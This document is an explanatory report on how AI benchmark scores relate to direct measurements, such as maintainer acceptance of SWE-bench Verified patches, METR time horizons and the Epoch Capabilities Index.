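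In their experiment, the actual gain in three training runs of a language model was about half of what the idealised reweighting gives at the same d, which suggests how much the fixed pool leaves out. A fixed reward model scored the results, so the experiment could not show how much of that gain people would have noticed. Measuring that would require people to grade answers written after the training.

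## Checking a coding benchmark against project maintainers

Programming benchmarks often do not need an AI judge, because a computer can run the code and check what it does. *SWE-bench Verified*, a set of 500 programming tasks, became a standard measure of how well AI systems write software. Each task comes from an issue, such as a bug report, in one of 12 open-source Python projects, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. The AI system receives the issue and the project's code from before a human developer fixed it, and writes a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. A program then runs tests that the system has not seen. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed, and the others check that the patch has not broken anything else. The system gets credit only if every test passes.

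The share of tasks solved is a proxy index. Whether the work is usable depends on a project's *maintainers*, the developers who decide which patches to merge into the code. Even if a patch passes every test, they can refuse it because it is hard to read, ignores the project's conventions or breaks something the tests don't cover. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reported how many passing patches maintainers would accept.

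### What four maintainers accepted

METR recruited two maintainers from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one from Sphinx, a documentation tool, and one from pytest, a testing tool. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches on GitHub, where they normally review code, and either accepted each one or requested changes. The patches came from GPT-5 and four versions of Anthropic's Claude, the newest from September 2025. METR told the maintainers that humans had written some of the patches they would see, but not who had written each one. It also told them to ignore missing tests, because nobody had prompted the AI systems to write any.

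The main analysis uses only reviews of patches that had passed the automated tests and counts all failing patches as refused. METR also included 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divides the AI acceptance rates by 0.68, so that 100% means the AI patches were accepted as often as the human ones.

The automated score was on average 34.9 percentage points higher than the acceptance rate before this adjustment and 24.2 points higher (standard error 2.7) after it. Based on METR's counts, about 57% of the AI patches passed the tests. The maintainers therefore accepted about 22% of all AI patches, or 33% after the adjustment. They rejected about 61% of the patches that passed, or 42% after the adjustment, which METR summarizes as roughly half.

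The correction factor is 33/57, or 0.58. It is below 1 because the benchmark overstates the acceptance rate, whereas counts of birds understate the population. For a system that scores 60% on the benchmark, the ratio gives an adjusted acceptance rate of about 35%, and the difference estimator, which subtracts 24.2 points, gives 36%. At 80.9%, the best score reported by February 2026, the ratio gives 47% and the difference estimator gives 57%. The ratio fits better here because a system that passes no tests has an acceptance rate of zero under METR's rules. But the best system in the study passed only about 68% of its tasks, so both estimates at 80.9% are extrapolations.

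### Dividing by the human baseline

The adjustment treats maintainers as imperfect graders. If they refuse 32% of human patches that deserved merging, they presumably also refuse some good AI patches. Dividing the acceptance rate for AI patches by 0.68 corrects for this only if all the human patches were good enough to merge, maintainers recognise good AI patches as often as good human ones, and they never accept a bad patch. The adjustment is the Rogan–Gladen correction with a sensitivity of 0.68 and a specificity of 1.

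The result depends heavily on the last two assumptions. Maintainers accepted about 39% of the passing AI patches, and dividing by 0.68 gives an estimate that 58% deserve merging. If maintainers also accepted 10% of bad patches, the share would be (0.39 − 0.10)/(0.68 − 0.10), or 50%. But good AI patches may only just meet the standard, in which case maintainers would refuse more of them. If maintainers accepted only half of the good AI patches and no bad ones, the share would be 78%.

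Some evidence suggests that many refusals were close decisions. Maintainers also rated each patch's progress towards being mergeable, and about 85% of the human patches scored at least 80%. If that score counts as success, the unadjusted gap between tests and maintainers falls from 34.9 to 23.8 points. METR calls the adjusted results very similar to the main ones, but dividing by the 85% human rate should leave a gap of only about 18 points. Part of the main gap therefore reflects how strict maintainers are about small remaining problems.

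The baseline also adds sampling error that METR leaves out of its intervals. The 68% baseline comes from 47 human patches, so its standard error is nearly 7 points, or 10% of its value. Including this error raises the standard error of the gap from 2.7 to about 4.3 points and widens the 95% interval from 19–30 to 16–33, which is still clearly above zero. METR also resampled patches as if they were independent, but the five systems worked on the same issues and only four people reviewed the patches, so even the wider interval is probably too narrow.

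The unadjusted figure is better for predicting what these maintainers would do with a patch as submitted, while the adjusted one is better for comparing AI patches with human work. Even the adjusted comparison is unequal, because most human developers get feedback and revise before a project merges their patch, and the AI systems had one attempt. METR warns that its results do not show a fundamental limit on the systems' abilities, since feedback or better prompting might fix many of the problems.

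### One factor for all models

METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of the Claude models, which affects the correction factor. Without GPT-5, the average adjusted gap falls from 24.2 to 20.6 points, which implies a gap of roughly 39 points for GPT-5 alone.

| | Passed the tests | Accepted, adjusted | Correction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude models | 55% | 34% | 0.62 |
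| GPT-5 | 66% | 27% | 0.41 |

Applying the Claude factor to GPT-5 would give an acceptance rate of 41% instead of 27%. GPT-5 passed more tests than the average Claude model, but maintainers accepted fewer of its patches. The difference between the two gaps is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The relation between test scores and maintainer acceptance also changed between successive Claude models. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, the share of patches that passed the tests rose from about 55% to 65%, but METR found little improvement in the share that maintainers accepted, because most of the extra passing patches had poor code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then raised the test score by only about 3 points but mainly improved code quality. Someone who used a single factor to convert test scores into acceptance rates would have wrongly attributed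 most of the progress to Claude 4 Opus.

*Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, a 2026 study of 8,106 fixes that five coding agents proposed in everyday use, also found that the share merged varied by agent. This is weaker evidence against a common factor than METR's, because the agents did not all work on the same issues.

The projects differed as much as the models did.

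| Project | Maintainers | Adjusted gap (standard error) | Widening per year (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 2 | 18.3 points (4.6) | −12.1 points (10.0) |
| Sphinx | 1 | 23.3 points (4.1) | 21.4 points (7.6) |
| pytest | 1 | 43.1 points (5.2) | 23.7 points (10.5) |

The gap for pytest is more than twice the one for scikit-learn. Pytest had only one reviewer, so it is impossible to tell whether the larger gap reflects the project's standards or the reviewer's own. METR calls its 95 issues representative because AI systems pass about the same share of them as of the full 500, but that comparison covers only test scores. Maintainers of the other nine projects could be much stricter or more lenient even if the test scores were the same, so whether the factor applies to those projects is untested.

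### Is the gap widening?

Across all five models, the adjusted gap widened by 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. The 95% interval runs from about −1 to 20, so the trend is not statistically significant at the 5% level. Among models that led the benchmark when they were released, which excludes GPT-5, the gap widened by 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The gap appeared to narrow in scikit-learn. METR treats the trend as weak evidence.

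A constant correction factor would widen the gap in points as scores rise, so even a clear widening would not show that the factor had drifted. With a constant factor of 0.58, the gap is always 42% of the test score. The counts of passing patches imply that scores rose by about 29 points a year, which would widen the gap by about 12 points a year, slightly more than METR observed. For the unadjusted gap, a constant factor predicts a widening of about 17 points a year, and METR found 15.5. These data are therefore consistent with a factor that differs between models but has no trend over time.

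Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a blog post, interprets the same results much more pessimistically. It leaves out each model in turn and predicts its acceptance rate from the others. A constant rate predicted better than a rising line, with a squared error of 0.0100 against 0.0129, and the post concludes that AI systems had not improved at programming for over a year. If so, the drift would be severe, because test scores kept rising. But five data points are too few to support this conclusion. Leaving one out can change the slope of the line a lot, so a constant can predict better even if the true rate is rising. A comment on the LessWrong copy of the post adds that METR's sample mixed flagship models with smaller ones, which could hide a trend.

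### When the tests reject good patches

Counting every failing patch as refused is correct only if the tests never reject a patch that a maintainer would accept. METR checked 31 failing patches for 27 issues and found one issue (3.7%) where the tests had rejected valid work. If maintainers would accept 3.7% of all failing patches, the adjusted acceptance rate would rise by about 2 points and the gap would fall to 22 points. But the 95% interval for 1 in 27 reaches 19%, and at that rate the gap would be only about 12 points. The 31 patches, which came from a pilot and a later check, were also not chosen at random.

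OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) seems to contradict METR's result. OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of 138 problems and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution did not need. One test imported a function by a name that the issue never mentioned. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One issue described a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also covered two other bugs that the same human patch had fixed.

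The two figures differ so much largely because of how OpenAI and METR chose their samples. OpenAI looked only at problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. Flawed tests make even good systems fail, so this sample contains a larger share of flawed problems than the full benchmark. The 59.4% corresponds to 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500. That is a minimum, because the other 362 problems could contain flaws too, but it is still higher than the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research institute, had estimated.

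OpenAI also counted flawed problems, while METR counted failing patches that maintainers would accept. A problem is flawed if its tests would reject some correct solution, but a patch that fails those tests may still be wrong or too poorly written to merge. Suppose that half of the failing patches on flawed problems were functionally correct and that maintainers accepted 39% of those, the same rate as for passing patches. Even if 59% of the problems in a sample were flawed, maintainers would then accept only about 12% of failing patches. At that rate, they would accept at most one of 27 failing patches about 16% of the time, so METR's result is compatible with OpenAI's.

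METR's assumption that failing patches are bad was more reasonable for the models it studied than it would be for later ones. A weak system fails many problems through its own mistakes, but as systems improve, flawed tests cause a larger share of the failures. If a system failed all 82 flawed problems, they would make up 24% of its failures at a score of 32%, which is roughly where the oldest Claude model was. They would make up about half at 68%, and about 86% at 80.9%. These are upper limits, since systems do pass some of the flawed problems. METR's check on older models therefore can't justify counting every failing patch by a 2026 model as bad. Maintainers could review a random sample of failing patches to estimate how many are acceptable. With 50 such patches and an acceptance rate near 4%, the adjustment to the gap would be accurate to within about 3 points.

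OpenAI also found that training had exposed models to some of the answers. For some tasks, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the human-written patch or details of the task description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, in one case after recalling release notes that named a parameter the tests required.

This makes METR's direct measurement less reliable as well. A system that has memorised the human patch may write something similar, which would pass the tests and satisfy the maintainer. Both numbers would then be higher than on new issues, and comparing them would not reveal the problem. Mercor, a company that sells evaluations, reports that five 2026 models scored 11 to 25 points lower on its own unpublished tasks than on the public benchmark. That difference does not measure memorisation alone unless the new tasks are equally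 difficult.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review flagged 27% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks as broken, and human engineers flagged 34%. Some tests were too strict, while others checked so little that incomplete patches could pass. A correction for this benchmark would need to account for both kinds of error.

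### An earlier study and the missing revisions

METR's *Research Update* had already compared tests with human review on a small scale in August 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects. Human developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. The model's patches passed the developers' tests 38% of the time (±19 points). METR's staff reviewed 15 patches and judged none ready to merge.

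Only four of those 15 patches had passed the tests. If reviewers accepted 39% of passing patches, as in the later study, they would reject all four about 14% of the time. The earlier standard was also stricter, because reviewers required the AI system to write adequate tests, which all four patches lacked. In the 2026 study, METR told maintainers to ignore this requirement. The earlier result of zero accepted patches is therefore no evidence that acceptance later improved.

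Reviewers in the August study estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch ready to merge, about a third of the time the original developers had taken. METR calls this estimate very rough. If it is about right, a refused patch could still save a developer much of the work, which a yes-or-no decision does not show. Whether it saves time also depends on how long the developer spends checking it.

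Neither study let an AI system respond to the reviewer's comments. A maintainer who asks for shorter code or missing documentation might get an acceptable patch on the second attempt. Measuring this would require recording how much human time each system needs to get a patch merged. METR suggests a similar comparison between AI systems and human developers.

### Later models

No one appears to have repeated METR's blind review with models released in 2026. The closest work is *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. It describes a benchmark of 150 tasks created by maintainers of 36 open-source projects. The maintainers listed what they would require before merging a patch, including adequate tests and limits on unrelated changes. Automated tests and an AI grader check each patch against these requirements. A patch that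 misses any essential requirement gets zero, and others get a weighted score.

Maintainers therefore contribute their judgement to the index when they design a task, and nobody has to review each new patch. This makes new models easier to test, but it removes the direct measurement of whether maintainers would accept the patches. To find out how well the scores predict acceptance, maintainers would have to judge a random sample of the graded patches. Epoch AI's page on a revised version, *FrontierCode 1.1*, rates the benchmark "Not enough info".

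In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which has larger tasks and stricter criteria, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. These scores can't be compared with METR's acceptance rate of 22% or 33%, because the tasks are different and a patch that meets every essential requirement can still get less than full marks. A single conversion factor would work poorly even between two versions of the same benchmark. Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% on version 1.1 to 45.5% on version 2.0, which is 83% of its earlier score, while Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%, which is only 40%.

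## Predicting how long a task an AI system can complete

A conversion between two versions of one coding benchmark can fail badly, so researchers have tried combining dozens of benchmarks into a single index and calibrating that instead. They often use the index to predict an AI system's *time horizon*, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes to do the work. METR measures time horizons directly, but not for every system. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, one evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, and well-known systems such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had no published horizon. Companies usually publish benchmark scores on the day they release a system.

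### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's suite has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from a second to more than 20 hours. For most tasks, METR paid professionals to attempt them and took the geometric mean of the successful times. Where nobody tried or nobody succeeded, a researcher estimated the time. The AI system attempts each task several times, and METR records each attempt as a pass or a fail.

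METR (2026) sets out the next step in a note on its modelling choices. If a task takes people a time t, the chance that the system completes it is

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here h is the 50% horizon, since the chance of success is one half when t equals h. The slope β describes how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). With a slope of 0.7, the 80% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, so a system with a 50% horizon of 10 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 1.4 hours.

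METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a two-hour horizon does not mean that a system has a 50% chance of completing every two-hour task. It also does not mean that the system can work alone for two hours.

Researchers who calibrate an index treat this horizon as the direct measurement, but it has large errors of its own. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts come within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of 4. As in the bird surveys, random error in the horizontal variable (here, task length) flattens the fitted curve. This probably makes the 50% horizon too long for the strongest systems. METR roughly estimates that removing the error would shorten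 it by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. The choice of tasks matters more, often changing the result by a factor of 2 in either direction.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the human times and found that counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same number cancels out in comparisons between systems. A conversion fitted to METR's horizons can therefore predict what METR would report more safely than it can predict how many hours of human work a system can replace.

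### One scale for many benchmarks

The usual index is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI. Its method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who assume that one number, C, describes each system's capability. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the expected score is

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha(C - D)\big).$$

A system scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. If the slope is steep, scores climb from near 0% to near 100% over a narrow range of capability.

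The formula lets researchers compare systems that have never taken the same test. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 2, with difficulties of 2 and 3. A system that scores 73% on the easier one has a capability of 2.5, because σ(2 × 0.5) is 0.73. A second system that scores 50% on the harder one has a capability of 3. The first system's expected score on the harder benchmark is 27%.

Nobody knows the difficulties or slopes in advance, so Ho and colleagues estimated them together with the capabilities, using 1,324 scores of 179 systems on 38 benchmarks. Only about a fifth of the possible pairs of system and benchmark had a score. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does stretching the scale and shrinking the slopes to match. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the scale by giving one old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty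 of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI publishes the index on a different scale, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

### Turning the index into hours

Ho and colleagues took the systems for which METR had published a horizon, chose about 60% of them at random and fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon. They used the other 40% to test it. The resulting conversion is

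$$\text{horizon in minutes} = e^{\,3.69\,C - 4.58},$$

with an R² of 0.85. Of the 38 benchmarks, 18 shared enough systems with METR's data for the same test, and their median R² was 0.62. A benchmark of graduate-level science questions, GPQA Diamond, reached 0.75. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, reached 0.97, but on only about ten systems. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², so it predicted METR's mostly software-based horizons worse than simply guessing the average would have. Combining benchmarks clearly helps, since their separate quirks partly cancel.

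GPT-5 has an estimated capability of 2.65, so the formula gives it a horizon of e^(9.78 − 4.58), or about 181 minutes. That is 32% above METR's first estimate of 137 minutes. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 systems on a larger suite and put GPT-5's horizon at 214 minutes, with a 95% interval from 117 to 480. The formula's result is 15% below that estimate. The measured horizon of the same model therefore rose by 56%, which is larger than the formula's error against either estimate. GPT-5 may also have been among the systems used to fit the formula, so the close match is a check on the fit rather than a test of a forecast.

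An R² of 0.85 leaves sizeable errors because the conversion is exponential. If the systems were spread evenly on the index between GPT-4, at 1.60, and GPT-5, the typical error would be a factor of about 1.6, and 95% of predictions would fall within a factor of about 2.5. Overestimating the index, C, by 0.1 lengthens the predicted horizon by 45%, and the ten most capable systems in the study were all within about 0.2 of one another.

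The conversion line may not be straight either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, using a flexible curve to relate the time a task takes humans to its difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes but rises steadily elsewhere, so extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Many of the systems used to fit the conversion line span that easier range, where horizons grow quickly. If that made the line too steep, it will overestimate the horizons of stronger systems.

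### Forecasts and what came of them

Before the Epoch index existed, forecasters had already tried using a general index as an intermediate step. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, predicted benchmark scores from release dates, either directly or through an intermediate measure of general capability. They repeatedly fitted each method to older systems and tested it on newer ones, which is harder than testing on a random split. For the leading systems, the typical error fell from 12.5 percentage points with dates alone to 8.2 with an intermediate measure that summarised several benchmarks.

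In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast that the best systems would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified by the start of 2026, and 54% with only simple tools. They warned that their forecast might be too low. The best reported score by February 2026 was 80.9%, so the 87% forecast was about 6 points too high, which is within the error they expected from their tests.

Predicting horizons for new systems has been less orderly. In February 2026, one forecaster extended the Epoch index to predict METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's coding model. The two companies had published scores on only one benchmark in common, Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work in a computer's command line. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 65% on it and Opus 4.6 scored 63%. The fit nevertheless put Opus far ahead because of its very high score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles with the highest difficulty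 rating in the index. The forecaster suspected that the companies had chosen flattering scores to publish, and guessed 8.7 hours for Opus and 8.25 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

Two weeks later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores, including another very high one on ARC-AGI-2. When the forecaster added them, the model's difficulty estimate fell for ARC-AGI-2 and rose for SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5.3-Codex moved slightly ahead of Opus, although neither the systems nor their scores had changed.

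METR's measurement of Opus 4.6 also changed. Aigazine reported METR's first estimate as 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. In March, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve, and the estimate fell to just under 12 hours. Excluding publicly available tasks lowers it to 7 hours 11 minutes. The forecaster's guess of 8.7 hours is 40% below the first estimate, 27% below the second and 21% above the third.

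### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic began publishing its own version of the Epoch index, which adds scores from the company's internal tests. In *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistician who had worked with both METR and Epoch read the values off Anthropic's chart and fitted them to METR's time horizons. The fit had an R² above 0.99, but few Anthropic systems had both an index value and a time horizon, and Ho and colleagues warn that very high correlations are much easier to get with few data points.

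When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, it recalculated the index from 11 evaluations instead of 25. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* repeated the fit, and the predictions for older systems fell by 15% to 18%.

| System | Prediction with 25 evaluations (50% and 80% horizons) | Prediction with 11 evaluations | METR's measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.8 hours and 2.6 hours | 15.4 hours and 2.2 hours | none published |
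| Claude Mythos Preview | 40.3 hours and 5.5 hours | 33.8 hours and 4.6 hours | at least 16 hours, and 3 hours 6 minutes, on an earlier version |

For Mythos Preview, the first 80% prediction was 77% above METR's figure and the second was 48% above it. Some of the gap could be real improvement, because METR tested a version from February or March, while Anthropic's index described the version launched on 7 April. The statistician points out that the UK's AI Security Institute found a substantial difference between an early version and the launch version on cybersecurity tasks.

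At the recent pace of doubling about every four months, one or two months of progress would lengthen a horizon by 19% to 41%. That would account for much of the 48% but only about half of the 77%. However, work on a single model just before its release may not follow the industry's average pace, and even a 77% error is unremarkable for this kind of conversion. The result gives little reason to abandon the conversion, but also little reason to believe the R² of 0.99.

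The 80% result also gives a rough estimate of the 50% horizon, which METR could not measure. In the predictions, the 50% horizon was about 7.3 times the 80% horizon. If that ratio held for the early version, its 50% horizon was about 23 hours.

### Why the conversion drifts

A system's index value can change even when the system does not, because Epoch fits all systems and benchmarks jointly and a new release can shift the scores of old ones. A published conversion is valid only for the version of the index it was fitted to, so analysts have to refit the two together. An existing conversion also gives wrong results if the scale contains a mistake. In its first chart, Anthropic assigned the value 130 to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the June one. Ho and colleagues put those two versions 0.16 apart, so if the mistake moved the whole scale by that much, an analyst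 who applied an existing conversion would have underestimated every horizon by a factor of 1.8. Refitting the conversion to the mistaken scale would have cancelled the error.

Companies also choose which scores to publish. Suppose a system's results on eight benchmarks give estimates of its capability that vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the company publishes the best four. The average of those four is about 0.11 too high, which makes the predicted horizon about 50% too long. If every company had always been equally selective, the conversion would already account for this. The prediction is biased when one company publishes more selectively than the others, or more selectively than it used to. Epoch reduces the problem by running its own tests, taking results from independent leaderboards and requiring at least four benchmarks per system.

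Training towards particular benchmarks has a similar effect, but more honest reporting cannot correct it, because the scores are genuine. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of freely downloadable models do this more than others. If so, the index would overstate those models' general ability, and the same conversion would not suit both them and other models. The direct measurement might also be vulnerable. Opus 4.6's 40% drop on private tasks came almost entirely from excluding RE-Bench, a set of five public machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of these tasks, while Opus 4.5 had never succeeded on it. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any public task from the suite. METR thinks it more likely that Opus 4.6 is good at this type of task and that a few tasks can change a horizon considerably.

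As a benchmark *saturates*, with leading systems near a perfect score, small errors in it distort comparisons more. On the Epoch curve, going from 97% to 98% takes about ten times as large a gain in capability as going from 50% to 51%, so a single wrong entry in the answer key can distort the comparison between two strong systems. Nearly every system does badly on a new benchmark at first, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks. This may have happened with ARC-AGI-2 before Gemini's scores were available.

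The index and the horizon may also share a distortion that comparing them would not reveal. METR's suite combines 66 very short tasks with 162 mostly longer ones. A long task usually requires many steps to go right. If a system's chance of getting each step right rises from 90% to 95%, its chance of getting ten in a row right rises from 35% to 60%. Steady progress can then look like an acceleration once systems are strong enough for the longer tasks to matter. Many benchmarks added to the Epoch index from 2024 onwards also test long chains of reasoning, and they tend to have steeper slopes. Both measures show faster progress from about that time. They may both be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated measurements would be.

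When a single curve is fitted to short and long tasks, better results on the short tasks can lower a model's estimated time horizon. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as if the model had passed every task under 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9. The model's actual failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length.

### When the direct measurement runs out

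In January 2026, METR increased its number of tasks of at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. A month later, METR (2026) described even the larger suite as "now nearly saturated". No task in it is longer than 30 hours and very few are longer than 16. In May, METR added Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

A measurement of "at least 16 hours" can only rule out predictions below 16 hours. Predictions of 17, 40 and 400 hours are all consistent with it, so Mythos Preview's 50% result could not show whether the conversion still worked. Even within the suite's range, a strong system's result depends on a few tasks. If the estimate depended on ten independent tasks close to the horizon, the observed success rate would have a standard error of 16 percentage points. With a slope of 0.7, that error corresponds to a factor of about 2.5 in the horizon.

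The 80% horizon is a seventh of the 50% horizon, so it reaches any given limit almost three doublings later, which gives analysts nearly another year at four months per doubling. But it depends more on the shape of the curve. For recent systems, METR found that reasonable alternative curves shorten the 50% horizon by up to 35% and lengthen the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Doubling Mythos Preview's 80% result would put it above both predictions, although the same change of method would also alter the older horizons and therefore the predictions.

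The obvious remedy is to use longer tasks, but timing people on them takes a lot of work. Having three people complete each of 20 tasks of 100 hours would take 6,000 hours, or more than three years of full-time work, even if nobody failed. Researchers could estimate the task lengths instead, which would take less time but introduce the larger of the two errors in task length.

On 20 November 2026, METR presented new evaluations of publicly available models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title also includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original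 suite. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially. But when METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, its staff did not consider any of the results useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Those results raise a problem that longer coding tasks would not solve. The tasks in METR's earlier suite had clear instructions and success criteria that a program could check, and most benchmarks in an index have the same features. A conversion between the two can be accurate for such work and still be of little use for predicting performance on work that requires judgement.

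### Cheaper proxies for expensive tests

Other researchers have tried to replace expensive tests with a few well-chosen cheap questions. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) predicts scores on four benchmarks that require AI systems to act over many steps, including SWE-bench Verified. By the paper's figures, running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks costs about $600. The proxy can consist of only 100 questions from ordinary tests of reasoning, coding and similar skills, and most of these questions cost no more than a cent or two each.

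Song and colleagues choose questions that rank systems similarly to the expensive benchmark, and questions that distinguish well between systems in general. They then fit a regression that predicts the expensive benchmark's score from the answers. With about 60,000 candidate questions and only 14 systems, many questions would match the ranking by chance. To guard against this, they leave out one system at a time and predict its score from a proxy built using only the others. The average error was under 4 percentage points, and the proxy ordered about 85% of pairs of systems correctly.

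That is accurate enough for a developer who wants to check dozens of versions of a model during training, but less useful for choosing between two leading systems whose scores are 3 points apart. The proxy also predicts benchmark scores, not time horizons. On METR's suite, the horizon doubles with about every 6 points in the overall score, so an error of 4 points there would change the estimated horizon by about 60%. Leaving out one of 14 broadly similar systems also doesn't test how the proxy would work on a new kind of system.

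*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a way to get more information from benchmarks that have become too easy. The researchers gave an AI judge the full records, or *transcripts*, of how two systems had solved the same problem, and asked which system seemed more capable. Both systems had solved every problem used, so the judge could not tell them apart by score. The researchers calibrated the verdicts on systems of known ability, then used them to predict how newer systems would do on harder problems.

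For 16 systems from late 2025 and early 2026, this reduced the mean squared error by a factor of 5.3 compared with a baseline, or a factor of 2.3 in root mean squared error. The baseline was easy to beat because it assigned every new system the average ability of systems from the previous six months. A baseline that assumed progress would continue at its usual rate would have been a fairer comparison.

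In the most informative test, which looked further back, the judge did no better than the baseline in four of ten half-year periods in mathematics and science. It underestimated the first *reasoning models* in the study, which date from early 2025 and work through a problem at length before answering. This is the transport problem again, because the judge had learned from systems that solved problems in a different way. Hiding the systems' reasoning, which companies often do not release, made the squared error three to four times as large in coding, cybersecurity and science. The method may help to tell similar systems apart for a few months after a benchmark saturates, but it needs new direct measurements whenever the way systems work changes.

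### Using the index to measure acceleration

By November 2026, analysts were using the index to support claims broader than an estimate of a single time horizon. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the assessment's finding that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

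An index can detect a change in the rate of progress well even if it converts poorly to hours, because a constant error cancels out. In simulated data, Ho and colleagues reliably detected a doubling of the rate within two to three months. Changes in the index's contents remain a risk. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had earlier published a speed-up figure of 1.7, and that METR's was higher because it included unreleased models. METR put the likely range at 1.3 to 3. It also cautioned that the index covers easily checked tasks and might exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress before the acceleration might have been unusually slow. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

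Converting the faster growth into hours would greatly magnify the uncertainty. Ho and colleagues estimated that the leading systems gained 0.55 capability units a year, which multiplies the horizon by 7.6. Growth at 1.9 times that rate would multiply the horizon by about 47 in a year, and the interval from 1.5 to 2.8 gives multipliers from 21 to about 290. Anthropic's earlier rate may have differed from 0.55, but the range is wide mostly because the horizon grows exponentially with capability. A system that started the year with a horizon of 3 hours would end it between 63 and 880 hours, and METR's earlier suite had no task longer than 30 hours.

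*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, compares time horizons extrapolated from index scores with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. It argues that the extrapolations greatly overstate the length of research tasks that AI can complete, and that between June and October the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. Staff choose which tasks to give an AI system and may give it harder ones as it improves, so success rates can stay flat while the system gets better. A company could separate changes in the system from changes in the tasks by giving each new system a random sample of the previous year's tasks and having the same people judge the results.

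## Finding dangerous abilities that tests understate or overstate

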